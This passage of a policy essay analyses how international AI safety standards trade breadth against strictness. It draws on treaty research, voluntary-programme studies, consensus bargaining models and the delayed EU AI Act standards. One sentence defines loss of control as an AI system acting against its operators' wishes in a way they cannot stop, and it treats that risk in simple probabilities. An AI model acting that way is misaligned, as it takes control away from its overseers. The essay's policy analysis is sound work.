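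**Misuse** is mostly a weakest-link problem. If nine companies' models refuse to help a criminal make a biological weapon but a tenth company's equally capable model will help, the criminal can use the tenth. The strict and mild standards in the example would then both achieve very little, because each leaves at least one developer outside.

This is a little too pessimistic, because some criminals give up after a refusal, and a model that isn't capable enough to help them is no danger however careless its developer is. A standard against misuse therefore has to cover every developer whose models could help with the crime. That might be a handful of companies for biological weapons, but it would be nearly all of them for fraud, because even a modest model can write a convincing email. Developers that let anyone download their models matter especially, since users can remove the safeguards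 and nobody can recall the copies.

**Theft of a model** works in the same way but involves fewer parties. A thief, such as a foreign intelligence service, who wants one of the most capable models can go after whichever copy has the worst protection. If four companies have models of similar ability, all four need to adopt a security standard, along with the cloud providers and contractors that hold copies, because adoption by only three of the companies would do little to stop a determined thief. Other developers don't need to adopt it, which makes theft the clearest case for a strict standard with few adopters.

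**Loss of control**, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it, is harder to classify. It behaves like a total-effort problem because each adopter's care reduces the risk even if other developers take none, though it resembles a weakest-link problem in that one such system might be enough for a catastrophe. A criminal blocked by one company's model can switch to another's, but an accident prevented at one company does not move to another. If ten developers each run an independent 1% chance of an accident, the chance of at least one accident is 9.6%. Three adopters of the strict standard would reduce this to 7.9%, and nine adopters of the mild one would reduce it to 8.3%.

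That result depends on every developer's chance of an accident being small. If one developer outside the standard has a 50% chance of an accident, eliminating the risk from the other nine would lower the overall chance only from 54% to 50%. The calculation also assumes that precautions do not slow careful companies so much that a careless one takes the lead. People who expect this to happen will think the risk of losing control depends more on the least careful developer, and will want the standard to include every leading developer.

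Some safety research only needs to succeed once. If one company finds a reliable way to interrupt a runaway system and publishes it, nobody else has to find it. A standard adds little to the research, but it may later help get other developers to use the method.

These differences affect how international a standard needs to be. *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026) discusses a proposal that Anthropic's Dario Amodei made in June 2026. Amodei wants governments to require independent tests of models above a threshold of computing power, and to be able to block a model that poses unacceptable risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, or automated research that could speed up the other three. Internationally, he proposes a coalition of democracies that would coordinate their rules, share advanced chips with each other and restrict adversaries' access to them.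 All countries would take part only later, if at all.

Ryan argues that this coalition is too small. Biological weapons designed with the help of AI and systems that escape control threaten people whatever their government's alliances. Inspectors need to see the places where the risks are, which may lie outside the coalition. Governments that had no part in writing the rules also have less reason to follow them. He points out that diplomats designed the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspections for rivals as well as friends.

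Part of this argument fails because a harm can fall on countries other than the one where it starts. A poor country with weak hospitals would suffer badly from an engineered disease, which is a good reason to give it a say in the rules. But if nobody there develops advanced models, its adoption of a testing standard removes no source of danger. To prevent misuse, the countries whose developers can build dangerous models have to adopt the standard. A coalition of democracies would leave out China, and the Paris call has an even larger gap because neither China nor the United States signed it.

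Whether the coalition is large enough then depends mainly on the chip restrictions. If they keep outsiders' models well behind, the coalition will contain nearly every developer that matters for the worst misuse. If they fail, a criminal turned away inside the coalition can find a capable model outside it, and the members' strict testing will protect them much less. Ryan would like a wider forum, in which the United Nations, regional organisations and independent assessors certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. Rival states would have to agree on the tests and on what happens to a country that ignores the results, and Downs and colleagues would expect a wide agreement to become weak on those points.

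### Evidence against a simple trade-off

The idea that more members mean weaker rules depends on the usual model's assumption that every member has to follow the same rule, which Gilligan (2004) set out to remove in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* Suppose eleven countries, ranked from the one that wants the least pollution to the one that wants the most, vote on a single limit, and the member in the middle gets its way. If all eleven join, the limit will be the sixth country's preference. If only the five cleanest join, it will be the third country's, which is stricter, so admitting the dirtier countries weakens the rule for everyone.

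But many treaties do not work like this. The Montreal Protocol left members with different levels of ozone-depleting chemicals, and the Kyoto Protocol on climate change set different greenhouse gas limits for different countries. In Gilligan's own model, countries bargain over a list of separate limits. One country proposes a list, and if any country it has invited refuses, the countries bargain for another round.

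He works through a case with five countries. Without a treaty, four of them emit 1 unit of pollution each and the fifth emits 2, for a total of 6. If all five join, the fifth has to cut its pollution only to 1.34. The country that proposed the treaty cuts to 0.51, and the other three cut to 0.11 each because they gain so much from having the worst polluter in the treaty. Total pollution falls to 2.18. If the four leave the fifth out, it keeps emitting 2 units. The same three countries cut only to 0.33 each because they get less in return, and the total is 3.47. Leaving out the worst polluter therefore also makes the treaty less strict for most of the remaining members.

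The same reasoning applies to the ten AI developers. If the three careful ones accepted a 60% cut and six others accepted 15%, the total gain would be 27 units, twice what the mild standard achieves alone.

Gilligan's result assumes that one refusal stops the whole treaty, so no country he invites can stay out and benefit from the others' restraint. He acknowledges that the fifth country would be better off outside. This assumption rarely holds for AI standards. A company that declines one can usually stay out and still benefit, because the others publish the standard without it. A consensus standard is also normally a single text for all its users, which is closer to the eleven countries voting on one limit than to his list of separate limits. Separate limits take more work to agree. Thompson and Verdier argue in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design* that offering every state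 the same agreement wastes incentives, because compliance is more burdensome for some states than others, but that tailored agreements require much more negotiation.

Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, looked for the trade-off in 211 global environmental treaties and protocols. They recorded each one's features from its text and counted how many countries had ratified it by 2006. Their statistical model controlled for each treaty's age and subject.

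Treaties with specific numerical targets had 30% fewer ratifications than treaties without them, as expected if strict requirements discourage countries from joining. But clauses on monitoring and enforcement made no significant difference. Treaties with a procedure for settling disputes had 29% more ratifications, and those that offered all members financial or technical help had 79% more. Help aimed at developing countries had by far the largest effect, with 648% more ratifications. The authors conclude that policymakers do not necessarily have to weaken a treaty to get more countries to join.

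They also caution that many of these enforcement clauses may exist only on paper, in which case governments had no reason to fear them. In addition, the data include only concluded treaties, so they leave out any talks that broke up over a demand for tough enforcement. The number of ratifications can mislead too. The Kyoto Protocol had 109, far more than the 64 their model predicted, but many of the countries that ratified it had no emission target to meet, because the targets applied only to a listed group.

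Spilker and Koubi, two of the same researchers, reached a less hopeful result with different data. They studied how 162 countries acted on 220 environmental treaties between 1950 and 2000 and found that "hard" treaties deter ratification. Countries whose legislatures must approve treaties by a supermajority were also less likely to ratify.

Both studies are consistent with a trade-off, but a smaller and more manageable one than the usual account suggests. The finding about assistance probably applies best to AI. Small developers and poorer states lack the staff and equipment to test models, so help with testing could lead them to adopt the standards. It is unlikely to persuade the largest companies, which can pay for their own testing and have other objections.

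### What adoption achieves when researchers check

Adopting a standard helps only to the extent that it changes what a company does, and the evidence on voluntary programmes is mixed. The most detailed study here, by Potoski and Prakash, examined ISO 14001, an international environmental management standard from 1996. It requires a plant to review its environmental practices, assign responsibility for them and plan how to correct problems, but it sets no limit on pollution. ISO/IEC 42001 is a similar standard for AI. Setting up a system that meets ISO 14001 and having an outsider audit it cost from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per plant.

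The researchers studied 3,709 American plants subject to clean-air rules, 151 of which had an ISO 14001 certificate by the end of 2001. For each plant, they measured the share of months in 2000 and 2001 in which regulators listed it as breaking those rules. They estimate that certification reduced this share by about 7 percentage points, or roughly 25 days a year.

That estimate depends heavily on the statistical method. Without adjustment, certified plants were out of compliance 11.4% of the time and the others 12.5%, a gap of about one point. The adjusted figure is much larger because the researchers estimated which plants were likely to seek a certificate and concluded that those plants would have had worse records without one. Taken literally, the adjusted figure means that certified plants would have been out of compliance about 19% of the time without the certificate. That is possible,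 since plants with middling records were the most likely to join. But the method relies on the assumption that a plant's emissions affect its compliance only by affecting whether it seeks a certificate. The raw figures are also puzzling because the paper's summary statistics give 11.4% as the average for all plants, certified or not.

The study offers some support for open membership. Certification appeared to reduce time out of compliance by 6.5 points among plants with perfect past records, compared with 7.7 points among all plants. Poor performers have more to improve, so a club that admits them may achieve more than one that admits only good performers, though a difference this small could easily be due to chance.

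Potoski and Prakash also discuss Responsible Care, a programme run by the main association of American chemical companies. Like ISO 14001, it requires a management system. The association makes its members join and threatens to expel those that consistently fall short. Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied the programme in 2000 and found no sign that it reduced members' pollution. Potoski and Prakash suspect that ISO 14001 works better because outside auditors check each plant every year. Their explanation is plausible, but the two studies measured different things, and a plant can keep better records and hold the right permits without emitting any less.

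Other voluntary programmes have also had mixed results. Companies in the US government's 33/50 programme greatly reduced their releases of the chemicals it targeted. But electric utilities that promised the government they would limit their carbon dioxide emissions reduced them no more than utilities that made no promise. Potoski and Prakash do not claim that voluntary programmes can replace regulation, or that ISO 14001 would still work if the law were weaker. The plants in their study already faced government inspectors, and those inspected more often were more likely to seek a certificate.

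For AI companies, the closest evidence concerns the voluntary commitments that the White House obtained from 2023 onwards. In 2025, Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on eight commitments, using what the companies had made public. The average score was about half of the maximum, and the highest, OpenAI's, was 83%. The companies did worst on protecting their models from theft, averaging 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. These scores measure disclosure, and companies have good reason not to publish the details of their security, so low scores do not necessarily mean weak protection. Weak protection at even one company would be a concern, because the risk depends on the weakest link. The study also had no comparison group, so it does not show how much the commitments affected the companies' conduct.

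A costly requirement can still be widely obeyed, as one was for oil tankers. From 1954, international rules limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, but tankers went on discharging many times the legal limit. In 1978 governments agreed to require separate tanks for ballast water, which ships carry for stability, so that it would not mix with oil. The tanks were expensive and reduced cargo space, but almost every owner installed them, as Downs and colleagues note. Port officials could check for a certificate and detain a ship without one, which cost its owner about $20,000 a day. Hospitals, banks and governments could put similar pressure on AI companies by refusing to buy a model without an outside tester's report. But testing how a model behaves is much harder than checking whether a ship has the right tanks.

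## How the consensus rule delays or weakens a text

A committee has to agree on a standard before any company can adopt it. The need for agreement can weaken the text, because a reluctant member may accept only mild requirements. It can also delay the text, because members may hold out for the version that suits them best. Whether the text is weakened or delayed depends largely on what each member would lose if the talks failed.

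### How one reluctant party limits a text

Suppose four parties are negotiating a standard for testing AI models. A single number measures how strict the text is, and 0 means it requires nothing new. The parties' ideal levels are 1, 3, 5 and 8. If they fail to agree, there will be no standard, which counts as 0. Each party accepts any text that is closer to its ideal than 0 is.

If the talks failed, the party that wants 1 would be only one step from its ideal, so it accepts nothing stricter than 2, which is one step away on the other side. The party that wants 3 accepts texts up to 6, the one that wants 5 accepts up to 10, and the one that wants 8 accepts up to 16. If all four must agree, the text can be no stricter than 2. If any three can decide, the limit rises to 6, because the three stricter parties can overrule the most reluctant one.

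The party that wants 8 has the weakest position under unanimity. It cannot credibly threaten to walk out over a text of 2, because it would then get 0, which is even worse for it. An advocacy group that calls a draft inadequate may have the same problem, since the other participants know it would rather have the draft than nothing.

Letting three parties decide produces a stricter standard, but the outvoted party can refuse to adopt it if it is voluntary, so fewer parties may follow it.

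Most committees work between these two rules. One opponent among four voters could not stop a draft at an ISO or IEC enquiry. During drafting, however, the leaders must first try to resolve that opponent's objection, and a chair who dislikes conflict may keep trying for a long time. The limit for such a committee would lie between 2 and 6, depending on how readily its leaders overrule objections.

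Real negotiations are also more complicated than this. Parties can trade, so a company might accept tougher testing in return for lighter record-keeping. They also don't know each other's limits. A company that could accept 6 has an incentive to claim that it cannot go beyond 2, and the rest of the committee may weaken the text to win a vote the company would have given anyway.

### How the no-agreement outcome changes the bargain

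Now suppose parliament will pass a law of strictness 10 if the parties fail to agree. The three more lenient parties dislike that law so much that they would accept any text between 0 and 10. The party that wants 8 is only two steps from the law, so it refuses anything below 6. A text that all four accept must therefore fall between 6 and 10. It would probably not exceed 8, because all four prefer 8 to anything stricter.

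| No-agreement outcome | Texts that all four accept | Texts that at least three accept |
|---|---|---|
| No standard (0) | Up to 2 | Up to 6 |
| A law of strictness 4 | None | None |
| A law of strictness 10 | 6 to 10 | 0 to 10 |

The parties want the same things in every row, but the strictest text that unanimity allows in the top row is far weaker than the weakest text it allows in the bottom row. The prospect of legislation can therefore matter more than anything the members say to each other.

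Unanimity can also help safety. The veto favors the party that wants the least if the alternative is no standard, but it protects the party that wants the most if the alternative is a strict law. In that second case, letting three parties decide would allow the lenient ones to replace a law of 10 with a text of 3, provided the authorities accepted the text in place of the law. This is one reason the European Commission's power to refuse a listing is important.

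If the law is moderate, the committee cannot agree to change the overall strictness. At a strictness of 4, two parties want something weaker and two want something stricter, so any change in strictness makes somebody worse off. The committee could still work out technical details.

Parties are rarely sure whether a law will pass. If they think a law of strictness 10 and no law are equally likely, the party that wants 1 expects to end up five steps from its ideal on average, so it will accept a text of up to 6. The party that wants 8 also expects to be five steps away, so it will refuse anything below 3. If the chance of a law is one in ten, the party that wants 1 will accept only up to 2.8. So a threat to legislate makes a text stricter only to the extent that companies believe it.

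The European Union has a version of this threat in "common specifications", technical requirements that the Commission can adopt itself when harmonised standards are missing. *Common Specifications*, a brief from the Swedish trade agency Kommerskollegium, treats them as a possible fallback. *Standardisation in the context of European policy objectives*, from KAN, a German body that works on standards and workplace safety, reports that in May 2025 the Commission proposed writing them systematically into EU product law. Kommerskollegium warned that extending their use before the wider reform of standardisation could cause fragmentation and uncertainty. A company that wants a weak standard must weigh the risk that the Commission would write something stricter, although it might not.

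### When everyone wants a standard, but a different one

The four parties in the veto model reach their weak agreement immediately because none of them gains by waiting. Economists who study compatibility standards, which let products from different makers work together, have been more concerned with delay. Two makers of charging cables may both want a common plug, but each wants the one it already makes.

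*Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe, 2010) models a consensus committee as a series of bargaining rounds. Each member sponsors its own design. In every round, each member pays the cost of taking part and may find an improvement to its design. The member with the best design then asks the others to adopt it, and may offer concessions such as cheap licences for its patents. If anyone refuses, the committee goes to another round.

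Everyone benefits from a better standard, but the member whose proposal wins also gains privately. It may earn royalties, for example, or avoid redesigning its products. A member who makes a concession also loses more than the member who receives it gains.

An invented example shows why both conditions matter. Two companies each expect to gain 10 from continuing the talks, because either might still win. One now has a proposal worth 14 to itself and 7 to its rival. Adopting it would give them 21 in total, compared with 20 from waiting, but the rival needs another 3 to agree. If concessions keep their full value, the proposer gives up 3, keeps 11, and the deal goes through. If concessions lose half their value, the proposer would have to give up 6 and keep only 8, so it prefers to wait.

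In Simcoe's model, the committee adopts the first proposal whose quality reaches a cut-off. Some waiting is worthwhile because the technology improves. Simcoe shows that the committee waits longer than is best for its members as a group only if winning brings a private gain and concessions involve a loss. A larger private gain generally raises the cut-off, and a smaller loss from concessions lowers it.

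Simcoe cautions that whether delay produces better standards depends on the form that concessions take. If members reach agreement by putting something for everybody into the design, the delay may not improve quality much. On a safety committee, the easiest concession is often to narrow the text. Members can end the delay by dropping a topic or lowering a threshold, but this weakens the standard.

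*Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2009) examines the case where members can neither compromise nor compensate each other. Two sponsors each have a proposal, and each knows the quality of only its own. They argue until one gives in, which economists call a war of attrition. The winner receives a larger share of the benefits than the loser. The "vested interest", *v*, is the difference between the two shares divided by the loser's share, so *v* is 1 if the winner gets twice as much as the loser.

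A sponsor with a better proposal has more to gain from winning, so it holds out longer, and the better proposal wins. The price is the time this takes. A sponsor is prepared to wait for:

**Longest wait = (v ÷ r) × ln(μ ÷ K)**

Here *r* is the rate at which the sponsors discount future benefits, μ is the average quality of proposals, and *K* is the part of that average that comes from proposals better than the sponsor's own. Suppose quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the discount rate is 10% a year. A sponsor with a proposal of quality 0.5 would hold out for about three and a half months if the winner gets 10% more than the loser, nearly three years if the winner gets twice as much, and more than eight years if the winner gets four times as much.

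Farrell and Simcoe then add a neutral participant who does not know which proposal is better. This person lets the argument run for a while and, if neither sponsor has given in, picks a winner at random. By then any sponsor with a poor proposal has conceded, so a random choice between the two that remain is fairly safe. The results below apply their formulas to the same evenly spread qualities, and are percentages of what the two sponsors would gain if they adopted the better proposal on the first day.

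| How the committee decides | Winner gets twice the loser's share | Winner gets four times the loser's share |
|---|---|---|
| The sponsors argue until one gives in | 80% | 61% |
| Somebody picks at random on the first day | 75% | 75% |
| A neutral participant waits, then picks at random | 86% | 80% |

With a 10% discount rate, the best time for the neutral participant to step in is after about 14 months in the first case and seven in the second. The neutral participant should step in sooner when the stakes are larger.

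The paper suggests several candidates who could play this part, including independent committee members with a deciding vote, or a government agency that sets a deadline, accepts the industry's choice if it arrives in time, and otherwise makes its own. A deadline after which everyone gets nothing is hard to enforce, the paper adds, because the members can start talking again the next day, so someone has to be ready to decide when the deadline passes.

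### How business changed the internet's standards body

Simcoe tested his model on the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a volunteer body that works by "rough consensus". As the internet became commercial during the 1990s, the share of IETF participants from private companies rose from roughly half in 1993 to over 80% by 2001. If commercial stakes slow down consensus, standards should have taken longer as that share rose.

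He followed 2,601 draft documents that IETF working groups received between 1993 and 2003, and measured the time from the first version to the last. For each group he calculated the share of organisations on its mailing list that had commercial internet addresses, which he called the "suit-to-beard" ratio. But groups with many companies might also have had harder technical problems, which would have slowed them anyway.

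To separate delays caused by competing interests from other delays, Simcoe compared two kinds of IETF documents. The IETF publishes some documents as standards, which it endorses, and others as informational or experimental. Both kinds go through the same review, often in the same group, but companies have little reason to fight over a document that nobody has to follow. Delays that affect both kinds equally must come from complexity, slow chairs or a backlog. Any additional delay that affects only the standards and grows with the share of companies is probably due to the companies' competing interests.

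Standards took 774 days on average, and the other documents took 595. Simcoe estimated that each additional percentage point of private-sector participation delayed standards by 7.8 days, relative to the other documents. Participation rose by about 30 points over the period, which implies a delay of about eight months for a typical standard. The effect was larger for technologies closest to users, such as applications, where companies were innovating fastest and had more products to protect.

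The 7.8-day estimate fell to 5.4 days when Simcoe compared only documents from the same working group, and rose to 12.3 when he allowed for the chance that authors had moved controversial standards onto the easier track. In all of these estimates, private-sector participation was associated with slower standards. The figures come from the 2010 manuscript. *Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe 2012), the version published in the *American Economic Review*, has the same conclusion in its abstract, which links the slowdown to conflicts over who would profit from the internet.

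Standards with academic or non-profit authors took a further three to six months. Simcoe attributes this to such authors having little to offer in exchange for support, since they have no patents to license and usually take part in only one or two standards. This result is weaker than the one about companies, because it was not statistically significant when he compared documents within the same group. If his explanation is right, a consumer group proposing a clause on AI testing would have the same problem, because it has no concession to make that a large developer would value.

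Commercial conflict cannot explain all of the slowdown since 2001. According to Perkins (2024), the median time to publish an IETF document rose from 469 days in 2001 to 1,170 in 2022, while the documents stayed about the same length. Companies already supplied over 80% of participants in 2001, so their share could have grown by at most 20 percentage points. At 7.8 days per percentage point, that growth would explain at most 156 of the 701 extra days, unless each point came to matter much more. Perkins suggests increasing technical complexity and the natural ageing of the field as possible causes.

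The study also doesn't show whether the delays did any harm. Simcoe points out that users might gain from a slow transition, and that the quality of a standard is hard to measure. In earlier drafts he found that other documents cite standards that took longer more often, which could mean that the delay improved them or that people argue longer over important subjects.

### How far this applies to safety

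Simcoe suggests that his reasoning extends to certification programmes and codes of conduct, because these also determine who gains and who loses. He adds that in other settings the conflict may instead show up as poor compliance or rival standards. There are good reasons to expect the conflict to be worse for safety standards.

Farrell and Simcoe assume that both sponsors prefer either proposal to having no standard. That makes sense for charging plugs, where each month of deadlock costs both companies sales and gives them a reason to settle. But if a testing rule would cost an AI developer $1 million a month, each month of deadlock saves the developer that amount, while the people whom an untested model might harm bear the risk of waiting and mostly have no vote. Such a developer has no reason to give in first and may prefer that the dispute never end.

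A long argument is also less likely to end with the better text. Holding out is a sign of quality only if the sponsors of good proposals are the most willing to wait. Farrell and Simcoe acknowledge that other things can make a company patient, and that large firms are often less keen than small ones to have a standard at all. On a safety committee, a company may be patient only because it is comfortable with the present lack of rules.

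Parties can also compromise more easily on a level of strictness than on a choice between designs. Nobody can build a plug halfway between two incompatible plugs, so a committee has to keep arguing until one side wins. But if one party wants 60 days of testing and another wants 10, the committee can quickly settle on 30. Safety committees are therefore more likely to weaken a text than to stay deadlocked when the dispute is about an amount. Disputes over principle, such as whether outsiders may examine a model at all, are more like the dispute over plugs.

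Some safety work closely resembles compatibility work. The signatories of the Paris call for AI safety and security agreed to publish test results in a standard format. Most of them would probably rather have any reasonable format than none, though each would prefer the one its own staff already use. The IETF results are a fair guide to that kind of negotiation, and a neutral person with the power to pick a format would help.

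The comparison with plug makers also fits better when a law is on its way. A company that will have to satisfy a vague legal duty anyway may badly want a standard that defines what counts as enough. It then has something to lose from delay, as plug makers do.

### Why a legal mandate can make agreement harder

Nottingham (2025), in *Bridging the Gap Between Standards and Policy*, argues that legislators make consensus harder when they require a standard that does not yet exist. He is writing about internet standards, which are voluntary. This provides a useful test, because a standard that nobody uses doesn't matter. A law that makes a standard compulsory removes that test. The companies that the law targets can no longer ignore a text they dislike, so they come to the committee to defend themselves, and collaborative work becomes competitive.

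He adds that experts who are good at weighing technical arguments are not well placed to settle conflicts between values, and when they have to, they usually fail to reach consensus. Agreement on a worldwide standard is harder still because countries have different policies. There is also a question of legitimacy, since a technical body that represents nobody in particular would be making a decision that belongs to elected politicians.

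In Simcoe's terms, a mandate raises the private gain from winning, because the wording decides which companies must change what they do. In the veto model, a mandate also makes the no-agreement outcome stricter, which allows a stricter text. Because both effects can operate at once, a committee under a mandate may take longer than a voluntary committee and produce a stricter standard.

Nottingham advises policymakers to hint that they would welcome a standard, and to refer to one in law only after companies have shown that it works. He concedes that this requires people in the industry who already share the policy's aim, and patience from everyone else. The approach suits internet security better than AI safety, because if companies fail to agree after a hint, the result is close to having no rule. A company that would rather have no testing rule therefore loses nothing by ignoring the hint.

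His other suggestion is easier to apply to AI. He would have a separate body, under the policymaker's control but open to wide participation, decide how existing technology should serve the law's aims. It would not create new technology or policy. In 2025 the European Commission was starting such a forum for internet security standards. An AI equivalent might let engineers agree on how to measure a model's rate of dangerous failures, while a public authority chose the rate the law would tolerate, much as Levy and Perl propose. The engineers would then have less to disagree about, though companies would presumably lobby the authority over the permitted rate.

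### The European standards for the AI Act

The EU did what Nottingham advises against. According to the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a presentation for national officials, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 for AI standards by April 2025. Their joint committee, JTC 21, includes businesses, researchers, consumer groups and other organisations from more than 20 countries. The AI Act did not appear in the Official Journal until July 2024, so the committee had only nine months with the final text before its standards were due.

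The committee missed the deadline. In the second quarter of 2025 the Commission adopted a new request with a deadline of August 2026, the month the Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to begin. Even if the committee had met the new deadline, companies would have had no time to put the standards into practice before those duties began.

The presentation gives several reasons for the delay. Reaching consensus among so many interests takes time, the standards are technically complex and the first of their kind, and many of the experts had never drafted a standard before. The Commission had judged ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable, so it could not be used to save time. Nobody has separated these causes as Simcoe did for the IETF, so it is unclear how much of the European delay came from the consensus rule. The timeline also contains no evidence that companies stalled on purpose.

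The original deadline gave the committee 23 months. The Commission puts the average time for developing a European standard at about six years, so the committee was not slow by comparison.

The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that on 30 September 2025 the Technical Boards of CEN and CENELEC postponed registering any new AI project outside the Commission's request until the public enquiry on the requested standards was over. The Boards accepted that some of the postponed projects met a market need. They narrowed coverage to save time, not to win over an objector.

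A package of exceptional measures followed in mid-October, described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. The Boards asked JTC 21 to form a small drafting group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. A draft that passed its public enquiry could be published without the separate Formal Vote. The aim was to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026.

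Committees could already skip that vote if they made no technical changes. The package's change was to hold comments from the enquiry for the next version of the standard. Previously, a national body that found a draft nearly good enough could vote for it and press for changes before publication. Now it had to either oppose the draft or accept it and hope the next version would be better. This increases the pressure to accept a flawed text without changing the number of votes needed to block one.

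Some experts in the working groups objected. ETUC mentions their concerns about the measures but doesn't detail them, and adds that JTC 21's chair drew up an implementation plan that took the concerns into account. CEN-CENELEC defended the package as exceptional and temporary. The working groups would still see and comment on each draft, and the public enquiry would stay open to everyone. The critics' point was probably similar to one the European consumer organisation ANEC made in the debate on wider reform. CEN-CENELEC's *ANEC’s position on the Revision of Regulation (EU) 1025/2012* records ANEC's view that faster procedures must not weaken inclusiveness or transparency.

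The first standard to emerge, EN 18286 on quality management, did not depend much on these measures. Its working group agreed on the draft unanimously on 14 October 2025, the day the Boards began their meeting. The enquiry ran until 22 January 2026. The catalogue entry in iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) lists a formal approval vote closing on 11 June, so the standard seems to have gone through the separate final vote after all. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its adoption to 12 July and its legal effect to 14 October 2026, after the Commission listed it in the Official Journal.

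Quality management probably came first because the standard concerns how a company organises its work, and large companies already have systems for that. When the quality management draft went out for enquiry, the groups working on datasets and on bias did not expect a first working draft until December, and the risk management group was still dealing with requests to reconsider its text on the process of managing risk. This order fits Nottingham's claim that experts struggle with disputes over values, since a standard on bias has to address what counts as unfair treatment. But bias is also harder to measure than record-keeping, so complexity could explain the order equally well.

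The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028. For systems that had faced the August 2026 date, the delay was 16 months. In the preamble, legislators wrote that complying with the Act had become more burdensome than expected because the standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the authorities and assessment bodies that the Act requires.

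The postponement was reasonable in itself, because companies would otherwise have had to meet vague duties without the standards meant to explain them. But it harms future bargaining, because companies have now seen that a late standard can help to delay the law. Before the postponement, a company that disliked a draft had to expect the Act to apply in August 2026 whether or not a standard existed. In the veto model, the party that wants a strictness of 1 would accept a text of almost 10 if it were certain of a strict law, but no more than 6 if it thought the law had an even chance of being put off indefinitely. Farrell and Simcoe identified the same weakness in deadlines. The Commission could have set common specifications when the committee missed its date, but the EU extended the time instead.

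In October 2026, the Commission proposed changes that aim to cut the average time for a European standard from about six years to four, according to Prompt Media (2026), a Romanian news outlet. The proposal would set clearer deadlines for standards the Commission requests and make it easier to use technical specifications from outside the European system. In urgent or highly specialised cases, other standards organisations could contribute to the technical work. The proposal would also strengthen the duty of standards bodies to involve small companies, civil society, academics and public authorities.

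Under one provision, companies could use certain interim results to show that they comply with the law before the standard is complete. That would reduce what a party gains by holding out, because the others could start to benefit without its agreement. It would also give parties a reason to fight over the interim text, so some of the delay might move to an earlier stage. The use of outside specifications could have a stronger effect, because a committee that knows the Commission can turn elsewhere may dislike what happens if it fails to agree.

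Wider participation would slow a committee down, if Simcoe is right that members from outside industry find it harder to strike bargains. There are good reasons to include them anyway, but a committee may not be able to add members and also save two years. The European Parliament and the Council still have to approve the proposal, and Prompt Media's list of its target fields, which includes batteries, construction and cybersecurity, does not name AI.

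## Leaving out the risks that parties dispute

A committee that cannot agree on one topic can drop it and publish the rest. Many people who want international rules on AI would leave out disputed subjects, such as discrimination, privacy and jobs, from the start. Their standards would cover only the harms that every party fears, such as engineered diseases and AI systems that nobody can switch off.

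The argument for leaving out disputed risks has three premises. Parties that disagree about almost everything still agree about the gravest harms. They can adopt the same measure for different reasons, so they don't have to settle their deeper disagreements. And keeping a disputed topic in the text can block agreement on the topics nobody disputes. The conclusion also depends on a premise that supporters often leave unstated, that the people exposed to the omitted harms will be protected some other way.

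### Agreement on the gravest harms

Rival states have cooperated on shared dangers before. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) gives several examples. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Both sides gained from fewer accidents, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both countries also contributed to the interim version of an international scientific report on AI safety, published in May 2024.

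Researchers who want new agreements on AI have also converged on one measure. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed proposals made since 2023 and found wide support for a threshold of computing power above which a model's developer must accept oversight. Their review covers misuse and malfunction, including loss of control. They acknowledge that risks to the labour market, the environment and global equality matter, but exclude them because the proposals do not directly apply to them.

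This overlap is little evidence of what governments think, because people who write proposals for a treaty on extreme risks already believe those risks deserve one. In the terms used here, the proposals agree on coverage but disagree on strictness. The lowest threshold in the review is 10<sup>21</sup> operations, and the highest of the basic thresholds is 10<sup>25</sup>, which is ten thousand times as high. Some proposals would add a higher threshold above which only a joint international laboratory could build models. They also differ on whether to seek a binding treaty or rely on voluntary codes and standards, and on whether developers should prove that a model is safe or only that it lacks certain dangerous abilities.

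Rivals that agree about a danger may still be unable to work on it together. Bucknall and colleagues looked at four areas where rival states might cooperate and asked what a state would risk in each. Cooperation might speed up AI development in general, help the rival in particular, expose secrets, or give the rival a chance to do damage.

| Area | Example of joint work | What makes rivals cautious |
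|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking how much computing power a developer used | Inspectors may learn about a site's security, and a partner could hide a flaw that lets it fake compliance |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | Little secrecy is at stake, but states may steer the text to suit their own industries |
| Infrastructure | A shared computing cluster for safety research | A partner could misuse the machines or tamper with them |
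| Evaluations | Joint tests of what a model can do | Methods that draw out a model's best performance may also improve a rival's models |

The paper rates cooperation on verification and protocols as less risky than cooperation on infrastructure and evaluations. This is encouraging for standards, which belong with protocols and mostly record what every party already knows. But the paper does not compare how much each kind of cooperation would achieve.

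Their comments on evaluations complicate the case for the narrow agenda. Testing a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks may require a state to reveal sensitive information, while testing whether it produces false or biased content usually does not. So the dangers that rivals fear most can be the hardest to examine together, while false or biased content, which the narrow agenda would drop, can be among the safest. Bias tests would raise a political problem instead. American and Chinese testers could exchange questions about Taiwan without exposing secrets, but they might never agree on which answers were biased.

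### Agreeing on measures without agreeing on reasons

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein studied how people with incompatible beliefs make decisions together. Judges on the same panel may hold different theories of the law's purpose and still agree on who should win a case and on a modest reason for that ruling. Sunstein called this an incompletely theorized agreement, because the judges decide the case without resolving their disagreement about theory.

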